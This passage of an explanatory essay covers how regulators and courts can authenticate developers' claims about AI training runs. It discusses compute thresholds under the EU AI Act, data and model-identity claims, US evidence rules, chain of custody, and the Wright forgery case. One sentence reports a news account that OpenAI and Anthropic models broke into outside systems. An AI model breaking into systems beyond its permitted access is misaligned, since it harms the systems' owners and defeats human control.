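# Authenticating claims about AI training runs, with lessons from evidence law

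## What do developers claim about their training runs, and who relies on the claims?

Authenticating a claim about an AI training run means checking whether a model was produced in the way its developer describes. A training run is the computation that turns data and code into the parameters of a model. Developers of large models tell regulators, customers, copyright holders and courts how much computation a run took, what text and images went into it, and which of several models a paying customer is using. Few of these recipients can check for themselves, because the runs take place in data centres that the developer owns or rents, the data and code are usually trade secrets, and the finished model is a very long list of numbers with no readable history of how it was produced. Courts face a similar difficulty when one party presents a digital record and the other doubts it. They first require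 authentication, which means showing that an item is what its proponent claims it is. Authentication doesn't establish that the contents are true, since a genuine logbook can contain false entries.

### What a training run leaves behind

A run begins with model weights, the numbers that define the model, at random values. A random-number generator supplies them, and a single starting value, the seed, fixes what the generator will produce. The program then takes a batch of training data, measures how badly the current model predicts it, works out for each number which small change would reduce the error, and makes that change. In its simplest form one step is

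$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where $w_t$ stands for the model weights after $t$ steps, $g_t$ for the slope of the error on that batch, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. A large run repeats this a great many times, over weeks or months, on thousands of chips.

After a training run, the developer has the training data, the code and its settings, the random seed, the logs (a running record of errors, speeds, crashes and restarts), the checkpoints (copies of the model weights saved during training) and the final model weights. These are all ordinary computer files that the developer can copy, edit or delete.

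A sceptic generally can't check a developer's claims about a training run by repeating it with the same data, code and seed and comparing the results. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024), a joint project of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute and the security startup Mithril Security, explains that identical code and data can produce different model weights each time, and that repeating a large run would cost too much anyway. So a developer who publishes the data, code and seed still hasn't shown that they produced the model.

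The amount of computation in a training run, or compute, is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers takes about two billion FLOP. Regulators care about totals near $10^{25}$ FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustained $10^{15}$ FLOP per second would reach that total in $10^{6}$ seconds, or roughly twelve days.

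Other tools tie files to dates and to people. A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file changes the hash. Under the common SHA-256 method, the word "hello" gives a value beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. A commitment is a published value, usually a hash, that fixes the contents of a secret file as of a certain date without revealing them. A developer could publish the hash of its list of training data in March and give the list to a judge two years later. The judge's expert could then recompute the hash to confirm that this is the March list. If an outsider might guess the file's contents, the developer mixes in a secret random number before hashing. A digital signature links a file to whoever holds a particular secret key, so a regulator can check that a company signed this exact document and that nobody has altered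 it since. An attestation is a signed statement that someone did something or that something is the case. The signer may be a person, such as an engineer who writes a letter about a run, or a device, such as a chip that signs a report of the software loaded in it.

The prover is the party that makes a claim about a training run, and the verifier is the party that checks it. When OpenAI sends a compute figure to the European Commission, OpenAI is the prover and the Commission is the verifier.

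None of these tools makes a statement true. A hash of a false log is a perfectly good hash.

### Compute, data and identity

Developers make claims about compute mainly to regulators, and in the European Union these claims help determine developers' legal duties. The main rule is in *Article 51*, part of the European Commission's online edition of the EU's AI Act. A general-purpose model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, counts as having "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than $10^{25}$ FLOP in total, unless its provider can show otherwise. It is then classed as a model with systemic risk. Under the Act, a provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of models with systemic risk must run standardised evaluations,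 assess and mitigate risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The same compute figure also has smaller consequences. The FAQ gives $10^{23}$ FLOP, together with an ability to generate language, images or video, as the sign that a model is general-purpose. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from most of the paperwork unless the model falls in the systemic-risk class. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's compute. To apply this test exactly, the company needs the original figure, and it will normally have to rely on the original developer's claim.

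Developers describe their training data to a wider audience, which includes regulators, companies that build products on the model, and the public. Copyright holders want to know whether their work was used, because a claim for infringement through training fails without that fact. Evaluators worry that a developer may have trained a model on the questions in a safety test, in which case a good score means little. Aguirre and Millet argue that only exhaustive knowledge of the training data would show whether this happened.

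A recent case before the EU's Court of Justice gives an idea of how someone without access to a training run fares. Like Company, a press publisher, sued Google in Hungary over the Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court referred several questions to the Court of Justice, some of them about training. In November, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) treated the training questions as hypothetical and therefore inadmissible in his non-binding opinion, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*. He gave two reasons. Training is not an "online use" of a press publication, and nothing supported the assumption that the publisher's articles had been used to train the Gemini models. Yet he was willing to presume that the chatbot had used the articles in composing its answers to users. A publisher can see such answers by typing in questions, but it has no comparable way to inspect a training run.

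Claims about model identity concern whether two models are the same or whether one derives from the other. A developer makes such a claim when it sells a service under a model's name, or when it gives an evaluator access to "the model we are about to release". Whether the evaluator's results apply to the released model depends on that claim being true. Aguirre and Millet describe a failure in which an auditor correctly certifies one model, the provider deploys a different one, and users cannot tell. Derivation also matters because a company that says it trained a model from scratch takes on different duties from one that adapted a model someone else had already documented.

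### The duties to report

EU law turns some of these claims into obligations. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of knowing that it will, whichever comes first. Providers can know this early because they plan large runs and reserve computing capacity in advance, according to the Act's preamble in *Recital 112*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. In the same filing, a provider may argue that its model is an exception, harmless despite its size, but it must substantiate the argument.

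Every provider of a general-purpose model, below the threshold or above it, also has documentation to keep. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires technical documentation, which the provider hands over when the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement arm for these models) requests it. *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents:

- the architecture and number of parameters;
- the type and provenance of the data, how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it, and the number of data points;
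- the computational resources, for instance in FLOP, and the training time;
- the known or estimated energy consumption.

Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk class are exempt from producing this file, but every provider must publish a summary of its training content. Confidentiality rules protect the technical documentation, so copyright holders see only the summary, and normally only the provider and the authorities see the compute figure.

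Article 53 allows the Commission to adopt detailed rules for measuring and calculating compute and energy, "with a view to allowing for comparable and verifiable documentation". The Commission's guidelines already contain formulas for estimating compute. A shared method is useful because it makes honest figures comparable and lets a regulator redo the arithmetic, but the regulator still has to rely on the provider's inputs.

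Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had stronger powers to check providers' claims. The European Commission's *Article 91* lets it demand documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, with fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, use independent experts, and request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. This access helps the AI Office check claims about what a model does, but it is less useful for claims about how the model was trained. An evaluator cannot determine a FLOP count from a model's answers, and source code shows what a program would do if someone ran it, not what the developer actually ran or for how long. Logs and invoices would help more, and the Commission can demand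 them under Article 91, but they would come from the provider.

The AI Office used its new power almost at once. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, under the heading "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, puts the number of recipients at more than 30 and cites a Commission spokesman as saying that the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright. The Commission did not name the companies. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the copyright questions went to developers who had not published the training summary or had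 ignored informal inquiries. So more than a year after the duty to publish began, part of the AI Office's work was still obtaining statements rather than testing them. In October, Euronews reported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after incidents in which their models broke into outside systems, because the AI Office found their voluntary disclosures insufficient. None of these reports mentions a question about a compute figure.

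Staff numbers limit what the office can do with the replies. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people work on AI safety. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) judged the unit for systemic-risk models small for its task and the supply of qualified outside evaluators even smaller. The office also prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", as the law firm WSGR notes. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

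U.S. states have gone further than the federal government in writing developers' duties into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning. It requires them to publish a report with each new model of that size, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework. A separate California statute, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. In both states, developers determine whether the frontier law covers them by counting their own training operations.

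President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary federal framework for frontier models, the most capable ones, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies would give the government up to 30 days to assess such a model before release, Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. An official has since called the framework final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But as of 13 October the administration had not published it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company has to state a compute figure under the framework, or how accurate that figure would have to be.

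The published regimes all rely on figures that developers report about themselves. In 2024, before the EU's documentation rules applied, Aguirre and Millet complained that the rules depend on trusting the provider, because no technical proof backs the documents. They added that competitive pressure and messy, experimental development give developers reasons to under-report how much training went into a model, even without malice. The new enforcement powers have changed the consequences of a false answer, and the Commission has some sources other than the provider. It can designate a model that nobody has notified it about. Its 2026 announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, also lists a whistleblower channel for people who work with providers and a complaint channel for companies that build on their models. These may well catch a crude lie,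 but a modest undercount that three engineers know about would be harder to catch.

### "We used this" and "we used nothing else"

Positive claims about a training run are much easier to prove than negative ones, whether they concern compute, data or identity. A developer can support a positive claim, such as "We trained on this encyclopedia", with one good piece of evidence, like a recorded stretch of the run in which the encyclopedia went through the model. To support a negative claim, such as "We trained on no pirated books", it must show everything that went in, and then show that this really was everything. The second step is difficult because an outsider can't tell a complete record from one that omits a dataset.

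A lower bound on compute is easier to prove than an upper bound. Let the total be $C = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$, where each $c_i$ is the compute used for one piece of the work. No piece can be negative, so any pieces that a verifier has confirmed add up to a lower bound on $C$. A developer can therefore prove that it used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP by documenting enough pieces to exceed that figure, and it can keep the rest secret. To prove that it used less, it must document all $n$ pieces and give some reason to believe that it has not omitted any, such as work done in a data centre rented under another company's name.

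The EU's notification duty requires evidence up front only for the positive claim, that a run crossed the threshold, even though that claim is easier to prove and few companies would have a motive to fake it. A provider that doesn't notify is in effect claiming that its run stayed below the threshold, but it files nothing and so submits no evidence. To examine that claim, the Commission must first suspect something and then use Article 91.

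A data summary makes positive claims about which sources a developer used, but readers tend to infer the negative claim that it used no others. A commitment to the list helps only a little, since it stops the developer from altering the list later but does nothing about sources omitted from the start. Claims about model identity have a similar problem. One test may show that a customer received the advertised model at one time, but it can't show that no customer ever receives a cheaper substitute, because that claim covers every request the service has answered.

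A verifier can get closer to confirming a negative claim by drawing a boundary around the computation and recording everything that crosses it. Aguirre and Millet built a small prototype in which a security chip in the server measures the software on the machine, then binds hashes of the code and training data to the resulting model weights. They argue that this lets a verifier rule out additional data. This is the right kind of evidence for the job inside the boundary, but the prototype covers only fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, so the record omits whatever went into that model beforehand. They acknowledge this limit and add that no third party had audited the system and nobody had yet tested its robustness.

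## What must be shown before a court accepts a digital record?

A record of everything that crossed the boundary of a training run is a computer file, and a judge must admit it before a jury can see it. In US federal courts, the Federal Rules of Evidence require the party offering the record, called the proponent, to provide only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it authentic. Most doubts about accuracy come up later in the trial, and for some kinds of record no judge ever examines them.

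Regulators don't have to follow these rules. The European Commission, for example, can read a developer's log without a judge's permission. But regulators can still learn from American courts, which have long experience with files that one side made, kept and now wants to use in its own favour. Training logs are usually files of this kind.

### How sure the judge has to be

A judge decides most disputes about admissibility under Rule 104(a) by a preponderance of the evidence, which means the necessary fact must be more likely true than not. The Supreme Court set this standard in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), and it does not appear in the text of the rule.

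Authentication has a lower standard. Rule 901(a) requires evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what its proponent claims. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court interpreted nearly the same phrase in Rule 104(b) to mean that the judge asks only whether a jury could reasonably find the fact by a preponderance of the evidence. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a file is the log of the run in dispute. If Rule 104(a) set the standard for authenticity, the judge would exclude the file. Under Rule 901(a), the judge admits it if reasonable jurors could look at the same evidence and put the chance above 50 per cent. The jurors then decide whether the file is genuine, and the opponent can try to convince them that it isn't.

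Judges can apply this lenient standard to records because jurors who decide that a log is forged will ignore it. Jurors have more trouble ignoring a confident expert whose method is worthless, so judges screen experts under the stricter standard.

Some trial courts have applied the more lenient of the two standards to requirements that the judge should have settled by a preponderance of the evidence, according to Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The committee, which drafts amendments to the rules and is chaired by federal judge Jesse Furman, proposed in May 2026 to write the preponderance standard into Rule 104(a).

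### Four ways to authenticate a machine's record

Rule 901(b) lists examples of adequate support. The simplest, in Rule 901(b)(1), is a witness with knowledge who testifies that the item is what the proponent claims. An engineer who launched a run and watched its log being written would normally qualify as such a witness.

Under Rule 901(b)(4), the party offering a record can authenticate it by its distinctive characteristics, such as its contents or internal patterns, taken together with the circumstances. In a training log, these might be machine names that match the data centre's inventory, or error values that an expert can reproduce from checkpoints saved at the same points in training.

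*United States v. Vayner* (2014) shows how this method can fail. Prosecutors accused Aliaksandr Zhyltsou of emailing a forged birth certificate from a Gmail address that began "azmadeuz". To connect him with the address, they offered a printout of a profile page from VK, a Russian social network, with his name, his photograph, some of his work history, and the Skype name "Azmadeuz". The trial judge admitted the page and the jury convicted Zhyltsou, but the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit vacated the conviction. The page was plainly about Zhyltsou, but the prosecutors had no evidence that he had created it, and other people knew the same details, including the government's main witness. The court compared the page to a flyer found on the street with Zhyltsou's Skype address on it. A training log has the same weakness if the only evidence for its authenticity is that it lists the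 right model and dates, since many people at the company could have typed those.

Rule 901(b)(9) applies to the results of a process or system. The proponent describes the process and shows that it "produces an accurate result". The original drafters had X-rays and computers in mind. For a training log, the proponent would explain how the program writes each line, which clock supplies the time, and how the lines reach storage.

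Since December 2017, Rule 902(13) has often let a proponent authenticate a digital record with a written certificate from a qualified person instead of a live witness, as long as the opponent gets notice and a fair chance to inspect the record. Its companion, Rule 902(14), covers copies of digital data, which experts usually check by comparing hashes. The certificate must contain what the witness would have had to establish in person. The opponent can still object that the information "is unreliable", according to the official note to the rule, which Furman quotes.

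### Genuine, reliable, true, persuasive

Much of the confusion in this area comes from treating four separate questions as one.

| Question | Applied to a training log | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Is the record genuine? | Did the training program write this file during this run? | The judge screens under Rule 901(a), then the jury decides |
| Is the process reliable? | Does the program record times correctly, even through crashes and restarts? | The judge, by a preponderance, if the evidence is expert testimony; otherwise mostly the jury |
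| Is the content true? | Did the run last as long as the entries indicate? | The jury, if the hearsay rules let it use the entries for that purpose |
| How much does it count? | Does the length of this run help to resolve the dispute? | The jury |

A log can be genuine but wrong, for example if the server's clock was off by a week. A reliable program may have written an accurate log that somebody later replaced. A log can also be genuine and accurate but have little probative weight, for instance if the developer trained the model in two runs and the log covers only one.

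The federal rules require proof of reliability only for kinds of evidence that the drafters considered risky, chiefly expert testimony. Under Rule 702, an expert's opinion must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The proponent must show that the opinion more likely than not meets all four requirements. An ordinary computer record introduced by a lay witness doesn't have to meet them.

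### When the entries are hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Judges normally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. Only a person can make such a statement, so log lines that a program writes by itself generally aren't hearsay. In 2015, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a map pin Google Earth had placed automatically from GPS coordinates wasn't hearsay. An engineer's note in a training log, such as "restarted after node failure, same settings", is a person's statement, so it needs an exception to the hearsay rule.

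The obvious hearsay exception is Rule 803(6), on business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The business must have kept it in the course of a regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. A custodian or other qualified witness can establish these conditions, in person or by certificate. Even then, the judge will exclude the record if the opponent shows that the source of the information, or the way the business prepared the record, indicates a lack of trustworthiness.

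The requirement that a record come from a regular activity can exclude records that a business makes in anticipation of a dispute. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway tried to use its train driver's account of a crossing accident, which it had recorded two days afterwards. The Supreme Court refused to treat the account as a business record because its main use was in litigation, not in running trains. On that reasoning, notes that engineers type during a training run are more likely to be admitted than a chronology that the developer's compliance team assembles after a letter from a regulator.

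None of this protects the developer when somebody else offers the record. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party's own statement isn't hearsay when an opponent offers it against that party. A copyright holder can therefore use an engineer's notes against the developer more easily than the developer can use them in its own defence.

### Lorraine and the credit card records

Magistrate Judge Paul Grimm explained how these rules fit together in *Lorraine v. Markel American Insurance Co.* (2007), which lawyers still use as a guide. The owners of a yacht struck by lightning were disputing an arbitrator's award with their insurer. Each side asked for judgment without a trial and attached emails to its motion, but neither offered evidence that the emails were authentic. Grimm denied both motions and wrote about a hundred pages on the requirements for electronic evidence. To be admitted, an electronic record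 must be relevant and authentic, satisfy the rules on hearsay and originals, and have probative value that is not substantially outweighed by the risk of unfair prejudice.

Grimm also described how far judges differ on authenticity, with *In re Vee Vinhnee* (2005) at the demanding end. American Express wanted to prove a cardholder's debts from its own electronic billing records. The cardholder didn't appear at the trial, but the judge still excluded the records because the company's witness knew too little about the hardware and software. An appellate panel agreed. It wanted to hear who could get into the database, how the system logged changes, and what backups and audits the company ran, even though American Express was a large company with no obvious reason to forge a bill. Most courts ask for much less, but someone who doubts a developer's log would want the same information.

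### Nineteen opinions on Rule 901(b)(9)

Judges seldom write about the process behind a computer record. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* (2026), an essay in the *Texas Law Review*'s online edition, reports that a search of the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis found nineteen federal opinions on authentication under that rule from January 2020 to April 2026. Twelve were in civil cases and seven in criminal cases, and three came from appeals courts. The evidence was admissible, or potentially so, in twelve of the nineteen.

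Proponents had used the rule in only two of the nineteen cases. The court raised it in ten, and the opponent raised it in eight, often to complain that the proponent should have used it (one case is counted twice). The evidence was found admissible in ten of the seventeen cases where the proponent hadn't relied on the rule. By subtraction, both proponents who did rely on it got a favourable answer, but two cases are far too few to show that relying on it works better. Thirteen opinions also mentioned a witness with knowledge as an alternative.

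Almost all the disputed evidence came from fairly complex electronics (phones, computers, GPS units and a banking system). Six cases involved raw data or messages taken directly from a device, the category closest to a training log. Another six involved documents that people had compiled from such data. The essay acknowledges that a search of written opinions misses every record a judge admitted without discussion, so the figures don't measure how often lawyers use the rule.

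The essay's more useful finding is that courts mix authenticity with reliability. A federal court in Louisiana, ruling on Google Earth screenshots of a roof, relied on a Ninth Circuit passage that would require the proponent to establish "Google Earth's reliability and accuracy", although authenticity required only proof that the images came from Google Earth. In *United States v. Gogic* (2025) a New York court declined to give blanket approval to spreadsheets of decrypted messages, partly because the government's certificate didn't establish that the information was reliable. A Mississippi court rejected data on a UPS truck's movements in 2023 because the certificates didn't address the system's accuracy. The Eighth Circuit was less demanding in *United States v. Gafford* (2025). It accepted tracking data from an Apple AirTag through a witness who had used the tag to look for missing mail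 but didn't know how it worked internally.

These judges had a basis in the rule's text, because Rule 901(b)(9) requires proof of "an accurate result", which puts a reliability test inside an authentication rule. Edward Imwinkelried, a professor of evidence law, wants to repeal the rule for that reason. Daniel Capra, who prepares the committee's drafts as its Reporter, agreed that the reliability language is misplaced but advised against repeal, since lawyers may need the rule for simple machines such as electric scales. The *Texas Law Review* essay is closer to Capra's position, but for a different reason. When a lay witness introduces computer data, as when an engineer introduces a training log, the misplaced language may be the only check on the data's accuracy before the jury sees it.

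### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 has a gap that AI makes more serious. An expert who uses an AI system to reach a conclusion must show that the method is reliable. But a witness who only runs the system and prints the result, such as a face-recognition match, may not count as an expert, and the jury can then see the result without any test of its reliability.

In August 2025 the committee published a draft Rule 707 to close the gap. The draft applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion would be expert testimony coming from a human. It exempted "simple scientific instruments". Two hearings and more than 70 written comments followed, according to the May agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026).

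Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Capra expected courts to confine the rule to machines that imitate human thinking. The American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, was less confident, and noted that the drafters' own example of a simple instrument was a mercury thermometer, which is far simpler than a Google Maps search (AAJ, 2026). At the January hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a witness objected to making judges translate a vocabulary written for human experts to fit "models and algorithms". The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) supported the rule's aim but warned that its text would let in more unreliable testimony. The Justice Department opposed the rule outright as "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist", in a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details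 To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

The rule also had supporters. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it because AI output often functions like expert testimony. Furman reports that the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought the problem already existed, especially in criminal cases.

In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover only "a product of artificial intelligence". The redraft ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. The proponent must also give notice. The committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment until it had consulted technical specialists in the autumn. That put the rule more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed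 FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

The Advisory Committee met in Boston on 15 October. According to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by Lawyers for Civil Justice, the committee's symposium was supposed to examine whether draft Rule 707 was necessary, along with a second draft, Rule 901(c), on deepfakes. Lawyers for Civil Justice also wanted the committee to consider whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine.

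The press mostly covered the deepfake panel. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) reports that Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee she did not expect there to be a scientific method of detecting AI images in future. However, only fifteen of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey that January had seen a party challenge a recording or photograph as a deepfake. Five days after the meeting, Brinsa still described Rule 901(c) as an unapproved working draft. Rule 707's fate is less clear, but its prospects look poor. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project, amid worries about burdens on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. The committee's parent body next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on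 Court Evidence Rules Set for May*.

The redrafted Rule 707 probably wouldn't apply to a training log, because ordinary software writes the log, even though the log is about an AI system. The rule would apply if a party had an AI system read the log and offered the system's conclusions without an expert. The draft's official note also directs judges to consider whether the system that produced the evidence was trained on representative data, which records it keeps and deletes, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. The admissibility of a model's output in someone else's lawsuit could therefore depend on what its developer says about the training run.

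Draft Rule 901(c) covers any item that a party says generative AI fabricated, including text such as a training log, which a language model can plausibly write in minutes. The challenger would first need evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication. The proponent would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic, and testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough. Capra has suggested listing signs that could support a challenge, such as inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and gaps in the chain of custody. Because the draft applies only to fabrication by generative AI, the old low standard would still govern a log that an engineer had altered by hand. This seems hard to justify when the jury would be equally misled.

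### A training log goes to court

Suppose a publisher licensed its articles to a developer until 30 June and sues, alleging that the developer kept training on them after that date. The developer replies that the run began on 3 May and ended on 18 June. As evidence, it offers the log, a text file to which the training program added a line after every step, recording the time, the step number and the current error.

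The log easily meets the relevance requirement. Under Rule 401, it needs only some tendency to make a disputed fact more or less probable, and the dates of the run do that.

To authenticate the file, the developer can call the engineer who supervised the run. She can testify that she recognises the log, that she checked it most mornings in May and June, and that this copy came from the server where the program stored it. That is very likely enough under Rule 901(a), even if she can't explain how the server keeps time. If the developer would rather use a certificate under Rule 902(13), the person who signs it should explain how the clock and the logging program work and how the file was extracted. A bare statement that the file is a true copy would invite the objection that succeeded against the UPS data.

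The publisher then raises hearsay. The objection doesn't apply to the automatic lines, because no person made them. But the log has a nine-hour gap on 11 June, followed by an engineer's note: "power fault, resumed from last checkpoint". The developer needs the note to show that the lines on either side belong to one run, so it must bring the note within Rule 803(6). To do so, it shows that the engineer on duty wrote the note at the time and that the team always recorded restarts. If the publisher has evidence that engineers rewrote such notes after the lawsuit began, it can ask the judge to exclude them as untrustworthy. That evidence would be hard to get, though, because it would be on the developer's own machines.

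A printout is acceptable because the rule on originals treats any readable output as an original if it accurately reflects the stored data. The developer doesn't need an expert to count the days between 3 May and 18 June. It would need one if it wanted the jury to infer from the log how many FLOP the run used, since that depends on the chips and how heavily they were used. In a 2021 case about food-benefit transactions, cited in the *Texas Law Review* essay, a New York court similarly suggested that an algorithm's output, unlike the underlying data, would require an expert report. A list of times and numbers is unlikely to cause unfair prejudice.

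The judge admits the log, and the jury has to decide what it proves. The publisher's lawyer asks the engineer whether anyone could have changed the server's clock, who had permission to edit the file, and whether another team could have loaded the final checkpoint in July and continued training under a different job name. She says she doesn't know of any such run, and the log records only one job, so it can't show whether there was another. If the publisher finds even one training entry dated 4 July in the developer's files, it can offer that entry against the developer without a hearsay problem.

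## How is a chain of custody kept, and what would one look like for a training run?

The engineer in the publisher's lawsuit couldn't rule out that somebody had edited her log or trained the model further under another job name. Lawyers address doubts like these with a chain of custody, a record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it. American courts have worked out many of the rules in drug cases, and the reasoning applies fairly well to files.

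### Who must account for an item

Many exhibits need no chain of custody because a witness can recognise them, as with a pistol identified by its serial number. According to the UNC School of Government's *722.1 Real Evidence*, North Carolina's courts ask for a detailed chain only if the item is hard to identify, or if it is easy to alter and there is reason to think it was altered. The standard example of an item that needs a chain is white powder, which lawyers call fungible because one bag looks much like another.

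New York's highest court applied its rule for fungible items in 2024, in *The People v. Melvin Baez*. Judge Cannataro wrote that, in principle, everyone who handled the item must identify it and testify that its condition didn't change. People who only carried a sealed package between locations don't have to testify. A bag of cocaine fell from Baez's jacket during an arrest, and he stamped on it. An officer tied the torn bag inside a latex glove, put it in an envelope and left it overnight on a desk at the police station. Her partner collected it in the morning, photographed the contents and sealed them. He also signed a complaint that gave the cocaine's weight as more than four ounces, over twenty times what the laboratory measured.

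The court upheld the conviction anyway. The gap had lasted a few hours, the envelope was where it should have been with the glove still inside, and the later seal was intact on arrival at the laboratory. Judge Rivera dissented. She understood the testimony to mean that a bag torn badly enough to spill its contents had reached the laboratory without a rip, though the majority read it differently. She accused her colleagues of abandoning their role as gatekeepers by leaving such problems to the factfinder at trial.

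Most US courts treat a gap in the chain of custody as affecting how much weight the evidence deserves. In *United States of America v. Sherman Mitchell*, Judge Henderson (2016) explained that prosecutors in federal court in Washington must show "as a matter of reasonable probability" that nobody mixed up or adulterated the item. No witness could describe how PCP samples got from a detective to the laboratory. Henderson called the gap minor because the trip took a few days at most and the chemist had checked the seals and compared the bags with the laboratory's intake records. She was more troubled that the detective hadn't labelled his vials, which left the bags as the only connection between the vials he filled and the ones the chemist tested. The court upheld the convictions, but Henderson noted that a bad enough break can still keep evidence out.

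Jurors then decide how much a gap matters. The model instruction in the New York State Unified Court System's *Chain of Custody* tells them to consider how long the gap lasted and whether anyone has explained the inconsistencies. In an opinion published by FindLaw, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit rejected an instruction that would have required prosecutors to prove the chain beyond a reasonable doubt.

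Courts in Washington, D.C., presume that officials preserved routine evidence properly until the other side makes a minimal showing of bad faith or tampering, according to the D.C. Circuit (2006). A developer wouldn't get that presumption, because it isn't an official and has a stake in what its log shows. In both drug cases, a laboratory also received the evidence and inspected the seals. A training log that stays on the developer's server never reaches anyone who would inspect its seals.

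### What a matching hash proves

The treatise chapter *§ 26.02 Real Evidence* points out that a witness can readily identify fungible powder if it is kept in a sealed envelope that each custodian marks and initials. A hash likewise makes a file identifiable.

Under Rule 902(14), a copy of electronic data needs no live witness to authenticate it if a qualified person hashes the original and the copy, finds that the two values match, and certifies this in writing. The notice and certificate requirements are the same as under Rule 902(13). According to the drafters' note in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2016), other reliable methods of identification may also be used, and the other side may need its own forensic expert to challenge a copy. *The Reliability and Rationale of FRE 902(14)* (Little, 2023) reports that parties have used the rule for data, text messages and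 recordings.

Suppose an expert copies a checkpoint from a developer's server and certifies that the copy matches the original. The judge now knows that the copy is faithful, but not what happened on the server before the expert arrived. The drafters' note gives a similar example, in which a defendant accepts that a copy of a hard drive is accurate but denies putting the data there.

A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since someone first hashed it. It can't confirm an earlier date written in the file, because the developer could have created the file just before hashing it.

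### The time capsule in *COPA v Wright*

Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, claimed for years to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who published the paper describing it on 31 October 2008. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA) asked the High Court of England and Wales to declare that he wasn't. The judge agreed, and the *COPA v Wright Judgment* (2024) is probably the most detailed public account of how someone faked digital records of his past and was caught.

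On 1 September 2023 COPA's forensic expert, Patrick Madden, reported that many of Wright's documents were inauthentic. Wright said that two weeks later he found two USB drives in a drawer. One held an image (a complete copy) of the computer he had used at the accounting firm BDO. The image was supposedly unchanged since 31 October 2007. Wright picked 97 documents from it. If that date was right, 95 of them were older than the Bitcoin paper or the first Bitcoin software.

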